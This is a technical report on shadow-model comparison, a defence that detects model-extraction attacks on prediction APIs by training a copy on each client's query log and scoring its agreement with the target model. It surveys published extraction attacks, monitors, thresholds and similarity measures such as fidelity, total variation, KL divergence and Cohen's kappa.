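# Shadow-model comparison: detecting the reverse engineering of a machine-learning model by training a copy on a client's queries

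## Model extraction and the idea of a shadow model

Shadow-model comparison tests whether a customer of a machine-learning service could be copying the model behind it. The defender trains its own model, the shadow model, on that customer's queries and the answers returned, then measures how closely the shadow model's answers match the original's. A close match means that the customer could have built a close copy from the same data.

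*Model extraction* means building a working copy of a private model from its answers to queries. The private model is the *target model*, and any account that queries it, honest or not, is a *client*. An attacker's copy is called a *substitute model*, and the defender's copy is called a *shadow model*. Few researchers have tested shadow-model comparison directly, so many claims about it are inferences from the much larger literature on extraction attacks.

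### The prediction service

A prediction service lets outsiders use a model without giving them a copy. The client sends an input, such as the pixels of an image or a loan applicant's age, income and employment. The service runs the target model on that input and returns either a label ("refuse") or a probability for each possible label ("refuse 0.83, grant 0.17"). The client does not see the training data, the algorithm or the weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training has set.

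Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined five such services: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, BigML and PredictionIO. All but PredictionIO returned probabilities or similar confidence values along with the label. Google and BigML also let model owners charge others to use their models, and Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. The products have changed since then, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, still describe clients who typically pay by the query and see only inputs and outputs.

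An owner whose income depends on query fees needs to keep the model private. A client who expects to make many queries has a reason to want a copy, since they can query it without paying fees. Tramèr and colleagues give two other motives. A copy can leak information about the people in the training data, and a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages against it as often as they like.

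### An extraction attack in three steps

The attacker chooses a set of inputs, sends them to the target model, and records the answers. It then trains a substitute model on the pairs of inputs and answers, treating the target's answers as correct.

For the simplest models the third step is closer to school algebra than to training. A logistic regression with *d* input features computes a probability *p* from a weighted sum of the features, and one can undo the last stage of that computation:

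ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub> + *β*

The attacker chose every *x* and received *p* from the service, so each query gives one linear equation in the *d* + 1 unknowns (the weights *w* and the constant *β*), and *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for the two-label models they tried, and 113 at most. At Google's price, this cost less than ten cents.

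A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an endpoint, called a "leaf". Attackers can't recover a tree by solving equations, so they used the confidence value to identify the leaf an input had reached. They changed one feature at a time and noted when the confidence value changed, which let them locate each test in the tree.

They then ran the attacks against the live services of Amazon and BigML, on models they had trained in their own accounts from public or artificial data. The attacks needed between 278 queries, for an Amazon model with two input features, and 4,013, for a BigML tree that predicts how people like their steak cooked. In each case the copy agreed with the target on every input tested.

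If the service returns only labels instead of probabilities, the attack still works but needs more queries, and the choice of inputs starts to matter. The attacker can draw inputs at random, search for inputs near the target's decision boundary, where its output changes from one label to another, or work in rounds. In each round, the attacker trains a provisional substitute, queries the target on the inputs about which the substitute is least certain, and retrains. Working in rounds did best on simple linear models, where an average of 827 queries gave a copy that matched the target on more than 99% of tested inputs. On small neural networks, careful selection of inputs helped little, and Tramèr and colleagues used 108,200 queries per model to reach 99.16% agreement on test data.

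These figures are from 2016, for small models, and they all describe attackers' copies. No defender trained anything in the experiments. The same three steps also work on much larger systems. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a page in a guide to securing AI, describes attackers who collect thousands of input-output pairs from a language model and train a copy on them for a fraction of the original cost.

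### Accuracy and fidelity

A thief may want a copy that does the job well or a copy that behaves like the original. *Accuracy*, the share of answers that are right, measures the first, and *fidelity*, the share of answers that match the original's, measures the second. A copy can score higher on one than on the other. Suppose a spam filter sorts 90 out of 100 emails correctly. A copy that repeats all 100 of the filter's answers, including the ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A second copy that sorts every email correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity.

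Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* and tied it to motive. Someone who wants to stop paying for the service cares about accuracy and has no use for the target's mistakes. Someone who plans to attack the target later wants fidelity, because an input that causes an error in a faithful copy is more likely to cause one in the original. Shadow-model comparison measures fidelity, since it measures agreement with the target. It probably also catches someone who only wants accuracy if the target is mostly right, because two models that are both mostly right must mostly agree.

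Fidelity always depends on the inputs over which one measures it. Write *f* for the target, *g* for the copy and *R* for the *reference set*, the inputs on which the two are compared. Then

fidelity = (number of inputs *x* in *R* with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of inputs in *R*)

and a different *R* can give a very different number. One of the trees that Tramèr and colleagues extracted was an email spam model. In one version of the attack the copy agreed with the target on 100% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole space of possible inputs, and on 87.20% of inputs that resembled the training data. Nor can a defender avoid the choice by checking agreement everywhere. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, even with the weights of both networks in hand, deciding whether two neural networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer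 scientists expect none.

Randomness in training also limits how closely a copy of a neural network can match the original. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, describe an experiment in which researchers ran the defender's own training procedure twice, with the same data, architecture and settings. The two networks still differed, because training starts from random values, takes the data in random order, and runs on graphics processors that do not round identically every time. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the highest fidelity that a copy reached in a study where the attacker had all the training data and settings. A shadow model is subject to the same randomness and is trained with less information. For neural networks, agreement somewhat short of 100% is therefore weak evidence that the client has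 failed to extract the model.

### The defender's copy

The service logs each client's queries and the target model's answers. The defender can train a shadow model on these pairs to try to learn whatever the client can learn from them. The system that logs queries, trains shadow models and issues warnings is called the *monitor*. It doesn't need access to the attacker's substitute model, which the attacker keeps private. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) presented the first published monitor of this kind, for decision trees.

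The defender has the log of the client's queries but may lack other data the client used. Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who holds part of a public collection of 1.3 million images, queries the target on a small share of them, and uses the unlabelled remainder to improve the copy. A shadow model trained on the log alone would lack that remainder and would probably perform worse than the attacker's copy. A shadow model can also cast suspicion on an honest client, whose large and varied workload may have produced enough answers to build an excellent copy even if the client never thought of doing so. The shadow model estimates what a client *could* have learned, not whether the client built a copy or intended to.

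A defender may have to work without knowing the target's algorithm. The owner of a model often does not run the service that sells it. A cloud host handles the queries and billing, and is well placed to watch for theft, but a customer may upload a finished model and keep its workings private. An outside security company hired by the owner may receive only the query log. Even the owner may not know the algorithm. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, point out that Google's prediction service of the time hid all details of the model and its training from the customers whose data trained it.

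The method is meant to detect functional copying, in which the copy gives the same answers as the original. It misses other kinds of theft. An intruder who breaks into a server and takes the file of weights sends no queries, so the log contains nothing to train a shadow model on. The same is true of much of what an attacker learns through side channels, such as a chip's power consumption or timing. Zhao and colleagues also describe attacks that target a single design choice, such as the number of layers in a network or the *regularization coefficient*, a training setting that controls how strongly large weights are penalised. An attacker may learn that choice from queries that would make a poor copy, and a shadow model trained on them would show too little agreement to trigger an alarm.

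### Two other things called shadow models

The term "shadow model" is older and more common in work on a different problem, *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's hospital file, was in a model's training data. Shokri and colleagues invented shadow models for this purpose. The attacker trains several models that imitate the target, using its own data so that it knows which records each model was trained on. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish the answers a model gives on its training records from those it gives on new ones, and applies this detector to the target. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the method had a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's.

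The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *shadow model* as a model that imitates the target and whose training data are known, including whether any given record was among them. Readers can assume this meaning in a security paper unless the paper defines the term differently. Both this use, in membership inference, and the one in this report involve imitating a target whose algorithm the trainer may not know. But in membership inference, the attacker trains the shadow models, and the secret at stake is the target's training data rather than the model.

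*Adversarial Treatment To Machine Learning Model Adversary* (Kesarwani, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), an IBM patent application filed in January 2019, uses "shadow machine learning model" to mean a decoy. It proposes a service that decides whether a client is an attacker and, if so, answers from a model that differs from the real one, so that the attacker copies the decoy. If each suspect gets a separate decoy, the owner can later compare a suspicious product with the decoys to work out who copied the model. The decoy has to differ from the target to be useful, whereas a monitor's shadow model is meant to match the target as closely as the client's query log allows. The two could be used together, with the monitor identifying the attacker and the decoy answering the attacker's queries.

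### Thresholds and errors

A monitor scores each client by how closely the shadow agrees with the target. This number is the *similarity risk score*, and a client whose score reaches a chosen cut-off, the *threshold*, triggers a warning. How well a threshold works is measured by the *detection rate*, the share of attackers flagged, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of honest clients flagged by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so neither means much without the other.

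The false-positive rate needs to be very low, because honest clients normally far outnumber attackers. If a service has 10,000 clients, ten of them attackers, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag nine attackers and about 100 honest clients. Only about one warning in twelve will be right, and an owner who cut off every flagged account would lose many paying customers.

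Both rates also depend on which attackers and customers took part in the test. NIST (2025) lists detecting suspicious queries among the defences against extraction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but advises caution because motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around it. A detection rate measured on attackers who did not know about the monitor may poorly predict the rate for attackers who do.

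## Training a shadow model without knowing the target's algorithm

To train a shadow model, the monitor needs a client's queries, the answers to them and a learning algorithm. The algorithm doesn't have to be the one that produced the target model, because two very different models can give the same answers. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this with a plot of points in two classes, separated by two different lines. Each line represents a model, and the two models classify every point the same way although their equations differ. A decision tree can likewise stand in for a neural network if it puts the boundaries between answers in nearly the same places.

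Without knowledge of the target's algorithm, a monitor may still train the shadow with an unsuitable one. The shadow then copies the target poorly even when the client's query log reveals a great deal about it, so the client looks harmless. Nearly all the evidence on the size of this error comes from attackers' substitute models, since attackers have the same problem.

### From query log to shadow model

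The procedure below combines the per-client monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues with the method in *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) for training substitute models to attack neural networks. The monitor's training loop is nearly the same as an attacker's, except that an attacker chooses the queries and the monitor has to use the ones the client sends.

```
on each query x from client c:
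    y = target(x)
    send y to the client
    add the pair (x, y) to log[c]

    if log[c] has doubled since the last round:
        split log[c] into TRAIN and HELD_BACK
        for each learning algorithm A on the list:
            for each setting h of A worth trying:
                g = train(A, h, TRAIN)
                count how often g matches the answers in HELD_BACK
        keep the A and h with the most matches
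        shadow[c] = train(A, h, log[c])
        score[c]  = agreement of shadow[c] and target on the reference set
        if score[c] reaches the threshold: warn the owner
```

The log should record exactly what the client received. If the service sends full probabilities and the log keeps only the top label, the shadow may learn much less than the client can. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, copied an image classifier for 200 bird species. Their copy was 54.8% accurate when they trained it on probabilities and 18.0% when they trained it on labels. For a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the difference was small: 92.4% with probabilities and 91.6% with labels. Training the shadow on probabilities that the service computed but never sent is also a mistake, because it gives the shadow information the client doesn't have.

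The monitor holds back some pairs to distinguish a learner that has picked up the target's behaviour from one that has only memorised the log. This works only if the held-back queries differ substantially from those used for training. The traffic-sign collection that Juuti and colleagues used has up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken from different distances and angles, and they made sure that no sign appeared in more than one dataset. A client's log may contain similar runs, such as successive frames from one camera. A random split would then put near-duplicates on both sides and overstate how well every learner performs on new queries.

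Held-back pairs are useful for choosing among learners but unreliable for the final score, because they come from the client's own queries. If a client sends only pictures of the digit 1, a shadow that answers "1" to everything would match all the held-back pairs but be useless as a copy of a digit classifier. The same problem can arise with artificial queries, as when Juuti and colleagues sent 102,400 artificial images to a classifier of handwritten digits, using a query method from Tramèr and colleagues. The resulting copy agreed with the target on random images better than the copies from the other attacks they compared, but its agreement on real digits was only 6.3%. (Their agreement figures on real images are F-scores that weight each class equally, so they differ slightly from fidelity as defined earlier.) Held-back pairs from such a client would probably have greatly overstated how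 well the client had copied the classifier.

The final comparison therefore needs a reference set that does not depend on the client, and the target's answers to it. An outside security company with only the query log has neither, so it has to use held-back pairs instead.

Retraining more often takes more computation but can warn the owner sooner. Kesarwani and colleagues suggest running the check at fixed intervals or after a certain number of queries. Retraining each time the log doubles, as in the pseudocode, limits the computation, because the logs from all the earlier rounds together are smaller than the latest one. But a client checked at 1,000 queries can then reach 1,999 before the next check. The first round also has to come early, because a few dozen queries can be enough to copy a logistic regression, and a warning at 1,000 would be far too late.

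### One decision tree per client

The monitor that Kesarwani and colleagues published in 2017 uses this procedure with a single learner on the list. The owner gives the monitor a warning threshold and a validation set, which is a sample of labelled inputs that resemble the training data. In the experiments, the validation set was a random sample of the training data, with a size of 5% to 10% of the dataset.

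For each client, the monitor grows a decision tree from the logged pairs. The usual algorithm starts with all the pairs in one group and tries yes-or-no tests on the features, such as "is the applicant under 40?". It keeps the test that leaves the answers least mixed within the two resulting groups, then repeats the process inside each group. The monitor updates the tree as queries arrive. It then runs the validation set through the tree to measure its *information gain*, which is how well the leaves separate the classes. The client's *extraction status* is this gain as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree, and a status above the threshold triggers a warning.

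The monitor relies on the target being a decision tree, though it requires no assumption about how the attacker picks its queries. All the targets in the 2017 experiments were trees on BigML's prediction service, so the monitor's learner always matched them. The denominator of the percentage also comes from the leaves of the owner's tree. Kesarwani and colleagues assume that the monitor has at least a partial view of the target, and expect better estimates from a fuller view.

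They propose a second measure that depends even more on the tree. For each leaf of the target, the monitor records the smallest and largest value of every feature among the client's queries that reached that leaf. These ranges define a box in the input space, and the monitor compares the volume of a client's boxes with the volume that each class occupies in the target. This measure of coverage requires no training, but the service has to report which leaf each query reached, so it can't be used on a neural network, which has no leaves.

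At the end of the 2017 paper, Kesarwani and colleagues said they planned to explore "proxy" models that could give the extraction status of a target whatever its type. In the abstract of the version they presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2018, they report results for neural networks as well as decision trees. Atli and colleagues still described the technique as limited to decision trees in 2019, which fits the 2017 version but conflicts with the later abstract. That abstract names the same two measures, information gain and coverage, but doesn't mention proxy models or targets of unknown type. The neural-network results are therefore weak support for a monitor that works without knowing the target's algorithm, because the researchers could have chosen the monitor's learner knowing that the target was a neural network.

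*Providing the status of model extraction in the presence of colluding users* (Kesarwani, Arya and Mehta, 2024), an IBM patent filed in 2018, takes a different approach. Its system summarises each user's inputs, compares the summaries with the class boundaries in the model's input space, and raises an alert about users who may be extracting parts of the model. This resembles the box method. The abstract covers machine-learning models in general, but the comparison requires knowing where the target's boundaries lie. The abstract does not mention a trained copy or any test.

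Oracle has applied for a patent on a "machine learning model attack guard" that uses a shadow model. According to The Daily Upside's *Oracle’s Patent Could Keep AI From Spilling the Beans*, the system identifies an attacker from its requests, then generates the shadow model to mislead that attacker. The shadow model is a decoy, like the one in IBM's 2019 application, and is not used to detect the attacker.

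### Two unknown algorithms

A monitor may not know which algorithm the target uses or which one the attacker will use for the substitute. It can often learn the target's algorithm by asking the owner. There is no way to find out the attacker's, because the attacker trains in private and may not have chosen one yet. The attacker can also keep the target's answers for a year and train on them again when better learning methods come out, so a client's score can become outdated even if the client sends no more queries.

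Attackers may not know the target's algorithm either. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes work out the model type, or the features it uses, before the main attack. If equation-solving would work against the target, it is therefore safest for a monitor to assume that the attacker will find this out.

Knowing the target's algorithm still helps the monitor choose which learners to put on the list. If the target is a logistic regression, the list should include a linear model. But a monitor that trained only the target's own type of model, with the target's own settings, would be assuming that no attacker could do better with anything else, and the experiments of Juuti and colleagues are evidence against this.

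### Why the score is a lower bound

Write *D* for the pairs in a client's log, and *F*(*A*, *D*) for the fidelity, on the reference set, of the model that learner *A* produces from *D*. Here a "learner" means an algorithm together with its settings. The best copy that the client could make has the highest fidelity over all the learners available to the client, a collection *C*. The monitor tries only those on its own list, *M*. If every learner in *M* is also in *C*, then

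max over *A* in *M* of *F*(*A*, *D*) ≤ max over *A* in *C* of *F*(*A*, *D*)

because the highest value in part of a collection can't exceed the highest value in the whole. The monitor's score is therefore at best a lower bound on what the client could have achieved. A weak learner makes the bound too low to be useful.

Suppose the target is a logistic regression with two features, each between 0 and 1, that answers "yes" whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 1. If the service returns probabilities, the client can copy the model exactly with three suitable queries, which give three equations for the three unknowns (two weights and an intercept).

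Suppose that the monitor's list contains only decision trees. A tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes, and a tree grown from three query-answer pairs has at most three leaves. The best tree of that size outputs "no" in a corner square with sides of length 2/3 and "yes" everywhere else. If inputs are spread evenly over their range, it agrees with the target on 83% of them, and a tree grown from three pairs would usually do worse. More queries improve the tree slowly, because it has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. With *n* steps it still disagrees with the target on a share 1/(4*n*) of inputs, so 99% agreement takes 25 steps. If the list had also included a linear model, the monitor could have matched the client's copy after three queries.

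This is why it helps to train several kinds of learner and keep the best. Adding a learner can raise the bound but never lower it. A sensible list would contain learners that fail in different ways, such as a linear model, a decision tree and a large neural network, because ten slightly different trees would all have trouble with the same diagonal boundary.

The bound holds only if the client could have used everything on the monitor's list. If the owner starts the shadow from the target's own weights, or adds some of the private training data, the shadow could score higher than any client's copy could. The score would then be a poor measure of what a client could learn from the log. The list can include public data and public models, because an attacker can download them too.

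Chance can also push the score above the bound. For a copy with a true fidelity of 90%, the fidelity measured on 1,000 reference inputs has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the monitor tries many learners on those inputs and reports the highest result, it will tend to pick one that scored high partly by chance. The procedure is therefore to choose the learner on held-back pairs and use the reference set only once, at the end. When a client's queries look nothing like the reference set, the learner that does best on held-back pairs may not do best on the reference inputs. A monitor with plenty of reference inputs can instead choose the learner on one half of them and score it on the other.

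Even with these precautions, a low score can mean either that the client's queries were uninformative or that the monitor lacked the right learning algorithm. Atli and colleagues tried uninformative queries when they sent photographs of retinas to four image classifiers, built for tasks such as recognising birds and traffic signs. The resulting copies were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate. A shadow trained on those logs would have scored low, correctly indicating that the client had no good copy. The tree in the example above would also have scored low, but for a client with a perfect copy.

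### What happens when a copy does not match its target

Juuti and colleagues tested how much an attacker loses by not knowing how the target was trained. Their targets were a handwritten-digit classifier with 98% accuracy and a traffic-sign classifier with 95% accuracy. For this test, they gave the attacker the target's architecture and varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of passes through the data.

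Juuti and colleagues compared three ways of choosing these settings. An attacker could follow a rule of thumb from earlier work, copy the target's own settings, or search for good ones by *five-fold cross-validation*. For each combination of settings, the attacker divides its labelled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has served as the test, and averages the results. They tried 30 combinations, which took 150 training runs. Four combinations were at the extremes of the range, 11 were random, and 15 were picked by a statistical model as promising from the results so far.

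The search made a large difference when queries were few. After 100 real images of digits, the copy that followed the rule of thumb had 40.0% agreement with the target, and the copy from the search had 82.9%. After 430 traffic-sign images, the figures were 4.8% and 32.0%. Some of this gain may have come from *dropout*, which Juuti and colleagues used together with the search. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less.

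In the digit experiments, the search also beat the target's own settings at this early stage. This can happen because settings that suit a target trained on about 54,000 images may not suit a copy trained on 100. By 102,400 queries, all the methods of choosing settings had reached about the same agreement on digits.

This result suggests that a monitor loses little by not knowing the target's settings, because the log contains enough information to choose good ones. But a monitor that relied on the rule of thumb would have underestimated the attack. For the client with 100 digit images, it would have estimated 40% agreement, when a careful attacker could already build a copy with 83% agreement from the same answers. The error was largest early in the attack, when a warning is most useful. However, a full attack on the digit classifier took Juuti and colleagues 26 minutes with the search,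 compared with 4.5 minutes with the rule of thumb.

Juuti and colleagues also tested how the copy's architecture affects the result. They built five networks for reading digits, with one to five layers and between 7,851 and about 1.09 million parameters, and ran all 25 pairings of target and copy ten times each. Copies at least as complex as the target almost always did at least as well as a copy with the target's own architecture. Simpler copies did clearly worse, and in some cases further queries left them agreeing with the target less than they had at the start. Juuti and colleagues explain this with a result from learning theory that an overly simple class of models can't reproduce every boundary a more complex model can draw.

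This suggests that a monitor that has to guess the learner's size should choose one that is too large rather than too small. However, the evidence covers only one easy task and networks of at most five layers. A large learner also still needs sensible settings to avoid memorising a short query log.

Architecture mattered more when Juuti and colleagues used the copies to make *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairings, examples made on the copy transferred to the target less well than they did between matching architectures. An attacker who wants a copy for making such examples therefore gains from finding out the target's architecture. That gain would barely show in the agreement between copy and target, or in a shadow-model score based on agreement.

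Results for larger image models are similar, with one important exception. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz argue that an attacker who only wants a model that does the same job doesn't need to discover the target's architecture, and can pick any reasonably complex one. They cite earlier work on *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher". That work suggested that many different students can learn from the same teacher.

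Orekondy and colleagues copied models that classified everyday objects, birds, indoor scenes and eye disease. The attacker sent the target up to 60,000 general photographs from public collections and trained a copy on the answers, starting from a public network that could already recognise many kinds of object. The copies were 0.81 to 0.96 times as accurate as their targets. Target and copy had the same architecture in these runs, but Orekondy and colleagues report that copying also works when the architectures differ, and that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. They also tested the approach of Tramèr and colleagues, which they describe as assuming a known model family, and found that it did no better than chance.

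Atli and colleagues repeated the attack and looked for conditions where it fails. They sent 100,000 general photographs to each target. Some targets, like the copies, had started from a public network already trained on general photographs ("pre-trained" in the table). Others were smaller networks, of five or nine layers, trained from scratch for their task. The pre-trained targets used ResNet-34, which, like VGG16, is a standard architecture for image recognition.

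| Target | Accuracy of target | Accuracy of ResNet-34 copy | Accuracy of VGG16 copy | Possible fidelity of ResNet-34 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% | 93–97% |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% | 46–63% |
| Animals and vehicles, pre-trained | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% | 83–94% |
| Animals and vehicles, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% | 46–77% |

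Atli and colleagues measured accuracy, and the last column converts it into a range for fidelity. If the target is right on a share *a* of the test inputs and the copy on a share *b*, both are right, and so agree, on at least a share *a* + *b* − 1. They disagree wherever only one is right, so they agree on at most a share 1 − |*a* − *b*|. These bounds hold however the two models' mistakes overlap.

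Changing the copy's architecture from ResNet-34 to VGG16 lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points against the pre-trained targets and raised it by two or three against the others. The ResNet-34 copy's accuracy was about 40 points lower on traffic signs, and 27 lower on animals and vehicles, when the target was trained from scratch instead of pre-trained. A shared starting point seems to have mattered much more than a shared architecture, though the comparison isn't clean because the targets trained from scratch also differed in size and training method. Juuti and colleagues also say that attacks of this kind benefit from correlations between pre-trained models.

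The results also seem to conflict with the finding that a more complex copy does no harm, since here large copies did badly against small targets. The queries probably explain much of the difference. In the digit experiments, the attacker started with real digits and built further queries from them, whereas Atli and colleagues sent general photographs to a traffic-sign classifier. A copy trained on few traffic signs depends on having learned to process images in the same way as the target, and a shared starting point makes that more likely.

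A monitor for image models should therefore include at least one learner that starts from a good public network, because attackers will probably use one. If the monitor trained every shadow from scratch, it would probably understate the risk from a client who sends general photographs to a pre-trained target. No experiment described here measured that error in a shadow-model score. When the target was trained from scratch, a low score for the same queries could well be correct, since the attackers in these tests also made poor copies.

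### The ceiling on a trained copy

A shadow of a neural network would probably not agree fully with its target, even with a long list of learners, careful settings and a very large log. A network usually has far more weights than the log has pairs, so many different networks fit the logged answers equally well but give different answers to other queries. The network that a training run produces depends partly on chance, as in the retraining experiment described earlier.

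A threshold above this ceiling will never trigger a warning, as when an owner sets it at 95% but trained copies of the target reach only about 93%. The ceiling also depends on the kind of target, since attackers can copy a logistic regression or a small decision tree almost perfectly. A score of 93% could therefore mean that a client has nearly reached the limit for a neural network, or that it is still some way from the limit for a tree. A monitor without information about the target's algorithm can't distinguish these cases, so its scores are harder to interpret as well as harder to obtain.

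The monitor can get some idea of the ceiling on fidelity by training two shadows on the same log from different random starts. Suppose they disagree with each other on 8% of the reference inputs. On each of those inputs, at least one shadow must differ from the target, so their rates of disagreement with the target add up to at least 8%, and their average fidelity is at most 96%. It could be lower, since both shadows may make the same mistakes. The calculation doesn't need the target's answers to the reference inputs, so an outside company with only a query log and some suitable inputs could do it too.

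The ceiling applies to copies made by training, but an attacker may copy a model in other ways. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, developed a direct attack that uses specially designed queries to work out the weights of a simple neural network from its answers, without training. The attack aims for a copy that gives identical answers on all possible inputs. A monitor that used the same queries to train a shadow with an ordinary learning method would get the usual imperfections, so it would score the client below the ceiling even if the client had an exact copy.

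## Turning agreement into a risk score

After training a shadow, the monitor runs the shadow and the target on the same reference set. It then reduces the two lists of answers to one number that the owner can compare with a threshold. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different numbers for the same shadow.

### Agreement on labels

The simplest score is fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues define it through the matching error rate, which they measure on two kinds of input. Write *f* for the target, *g* for the shadow, *T* for a test set that resembles the target's training data, and *U* for a set drawn evenly from the whole space of possible inputs. Then

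*R*<sub>test</sub> = (number of inputs *x* in *T* with *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / (number of inputs in *T*)

*R*<sub>unif</sub> = (number of inputs *x* in *U* with *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / (number of inputs in *U*)

and the two agreement scores are 1 − *R*<sub>test</sub> and 1 − *R*<sub>unif</sub>. Kesarwani and colleagues use the same pair to judge attackers' copies.

Either of the two scores can be the higher one. The copied spam filter described earlier scored higher on uniform inputs than on test data. A copied tree that predicts how people like their steak scored lower, with 86.40% agreement on uniform inputs and 92.45% on test data.

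### Distance between probabilities

Comparing only the labels that two models predict ignores how confident each model is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. If one model gives two labels probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models count as disagreeing although their probabilities are almost identical. If one gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49, they count as agreeing although the first is far more confident.

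If both models output probabilities, the monitor can compare those instead. Write *p*(*y*) for the target's probability of label *y* on some input and *q*(*y*) for the shadow's. One measure is half the sum of the absolute differences,

*d* = ½ Σ<sub>*y*</sub> |*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)|

averaged over the reference set. Tramèr and colleagues use this measure under its usual name, total variation distance. With only two labels, it is the mean absolute difference between the probabilities that the models give to either label. It runs from 0 to 1, so 1 − *d* can serve directly as a score.

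Another common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) log₂ (*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

which is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and has no upper limit. This makes it awkward for a monitor that uses decision trees. A tree usually takes its probabilities from the training pairs in a leaf, so a leaf with no fraud cases gives fraud a probability of exactly 0. If the target says 0.01, the absolute difference is only 0.01 but the divergence is infinite, and a single input like this makes the average infinite too. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a common alternative. It compares each model with the average of the two, then averages the results, and in this example it comes to about 0.005 bits.

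Comparing probabilities is most useful when a client may have an exact copy. The logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues extracted differed from their targets by an average of less than 0.000000001. A less exact copy could match every label in a reference set and still differ by much more than that. The team also copied a face-recognition model to within about 0.001, which was close enough to reconstruct recognisable faces of people in its training data. An owner worried about this kind of leak should compare probabilities as well as labels.

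Some targets return a number, such as a house price, and exact matches are then too much to ask. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, measures copies by

*R*² = 1 − Σ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ (*f*(*x*) − *m*)²

where *m* is the target's average output on the reference set. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that always answers *m* scores 0. Samuelson, an executive at the company Integrated Quantum Technologies, made copies with 500 queries each from two privacy-protected versions of eight models. Many of the copies scored close to 1, which Samuelson expects when the target is simple, but the two copies of a handwritten-digit model scored only 0.67 and 0.38.

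### Correcting for chance

Suppose a fraud model answers "no" to 99% of transactions. A shadow that has learned nothing and always answers "no" will agree with it 99% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic invented to compare human raters, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the two models gave their usual mix of answers independently. For each possible answer, the share of inputs to which the target gives that answer is multiplied by the share to which the shadow gives it, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the sum of these products. For the shadow that always outputs "no", *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, the same as the observed agreement, so κ is 0.

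The table compares this shadow with two others on 1,000 transactions, ten of which the target flags. The last column gives the kappa expected on a reference set in which the target flags half the transactions.

| Shadow | Flags | Flags shared with target | Agreement | Kappa | Kappa on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Finds half the target's flags | 10 | 5 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
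| Finds them all, but flags too much | 30 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 |

The third shadow has the lowest agreement with the target, but it would be the most useful copy to a fraudster, because the target will also pass any transaction that this shadow passes. Kappa computed on the original transactions doesn't distinguish the third shadow from the second.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain what kappa means and why it fails here. They consider a model that copies another's answer on some share of inputs and guesses on the rest. Kappa equals the share copied if the guesses follow the same mix of answers as the original's. Otherwise, kappa is that share multiplied by a factor that can make it much lower. The factor is 1 when the original gives every answer equally often, so a monitor can balance the reference set by the target's answers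 and read kappa as the share copied. But half of a balanced set consists of rare cases, so plain agreement on it no longer describes the client's likely success on ordinary transactions.

### Information gain and extraction status

The score that Kesarwani and colleagues use for decision trees is built differently. It starts from *entropy*, a measure of how mixed a set of items is. If a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the items in a set *S* belongs to class *i*, then

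*H*(*S*) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>i</sub>

A set with only one class has an entropy of 0, and a set with two equal classes has an entropy of 1 bit. Now run *S* through a tree, so that each leaf *l* receives a subset *S*<sub>l</sub>. The tree's information gain is the entropy it removes:

*IG*(*S*, tree) = *H*(*S*) − Σ<sub>l</sub> (|*S*<sub>l</sub>| / |*S*|) *H*(*S*<sub>l</sub>)

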